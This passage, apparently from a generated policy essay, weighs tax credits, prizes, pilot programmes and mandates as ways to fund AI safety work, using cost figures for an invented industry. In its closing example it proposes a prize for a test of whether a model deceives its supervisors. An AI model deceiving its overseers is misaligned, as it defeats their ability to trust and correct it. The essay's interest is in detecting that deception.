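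Some indirect evidence supports combining instruments. Dimos and colleagues found that tax credits work better in countries that use a balanced mix of credits and subsidies. Fornaro reports that credits that pay for both total research and increases in it are associated with more patent applications. Neither finding concerns prizes, and countries with mixed policies may differ from others in many ways.

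### Pilots that end

A pilot lets a government find out how much gaming occurs before it commits large sums. The Air Force offers a useful model because it ran open and specified competitions at the same time and scored them the same way. Four years after the open competitions began, Congress required every part of the Defense Department to hold them.

A dozen developers are too few for a reliable comparison between companies, but they might submit hundreds of projects. Officials could rank these, fund the best, and compare what happens to those just above and just below the cutoff. They would also have to record developers' unlisted safety work before the pilot starts, or they could not tell whether the funding displaced it. The comparison would still be imperfect, since a developer might use money awarded for one project to pay for another that narrowly missed the cutoff.

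The government should set an end date for new applications but keep paying for approved projects. If all payments stopped after three years, developers would avoid longer projects. Officials should also decide in advance what they expect to see by then. The national AI policies that Liu and colleagues studied would have looked like failures after two years, although some of their benefits came later. A pilot can show early on whether developers relabelled or displaced work, but probably not whether the research was important.

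According to Arbel, one advantage of research subsidies is that a government can reduce them if AI progress stalls and increase them if it continues. An expiry date makes a reduction easier, because the credit ends unless its supporters persuade Congress to renew it, so opponents don't have to persuade Congress to repeal it.

### Why not simply require safety?

All these designs use public money to persuade profitable companies to reduce dangers they create. In the invented industry, the broad credit costs taxpayers $105 million and adds $32 million of safety work. A law requiring developers to raise their safety spending by 10% would add the same amount at the developers' expense, and the government would pay only for enforcement. A mandate also covers developers that are not interested in a reward, which may include the most careless ones.

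*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* supports part of this argument. In Tsoy's model, minimum safety levels, audits of the provider and higher fines can all raise safety without a subsidy. A moderate requirement for the provider can also raise the industry's total profit. In the earlier example with ten deployers, requiring the provider to collect 6,400 batches of data, the amount that minimizes everyone's combined costs, would leave it $1.6 million worse off and the deployers $3.2 million better off. A 50% subsidy would produce the same amount of data but cost the government $3.2 million.

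But stricter rules might drive the provider out of the market. The model also assumes perfect enforcement and leaves out the catastrophic risks that worry supporters of mandates most.

The main weakness of the case for mandates is enforcement, because a government that cannot recognise safety work can no more require it than pay for it. A developer could meet the 10% spending rule by relabelling other work as safety, just as it could to earn a credit. The mandate would then waste less public money than the credit, but it would not make anyone safer. A requirement to pass a test would likewise encourage developers to neglect whatever the test leaves out. Mandates are therefore most clearly better than rewards where safety is easy to measure and developers already know how to achieve it.

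Arbel argues for starting with rewards partly on political grounds, because a tax credit imposes no compliance costs and no senator has to defend restrictions on American companies. Arbel also argues that rewards can produce the tests, methods and expert institutions that a later mandate would need. Once leading developers have adopted a safety practice, courts could also treat it as the standard of reasonable care in negligence cases against other developers.

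The political argument is weaker now that some developers support mandates, and ARI's credit has not passed Congress either. The measurement argument is stronger, but payments alone do not create expertise. For example, no federal agency reviewed whether the refined coal credit worked. A safety reward would build the ability to measure safety only if the law also paid for independent testers and gave them access to models and records.

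Arbel also believes that rewards can strengthen companies' safety culture, which affects what employees do when no regulator is watching. His example is the US nuclear industry, which set up its own body to promote professional safety standards after the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, before regulators wrote those standards into rules. This shows that industries can improve their norms ahead of the law, but the accident itself was a powerful incentive, and Arbel describes no government reward that led to the change.

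Arbel sees little downside to trying rewards, since they don't rule out anything a government might want to do later. However, a badly designed reward can displace useful work or intensify a race, and it gives the companies that receive it a financial interest in keeping it.

The law could limit that last problem by stating when a mandate will replace a reward. For example, a government might offer a prize for a reliable test of whether a model deceives its supervisors. If someone won the prize and the test cost $2 million to run, the law could then require each frontier developer to run it every year. A dozen developers would pay a total of $24 million a year, and the government would no longer have to pay them to look for deception.
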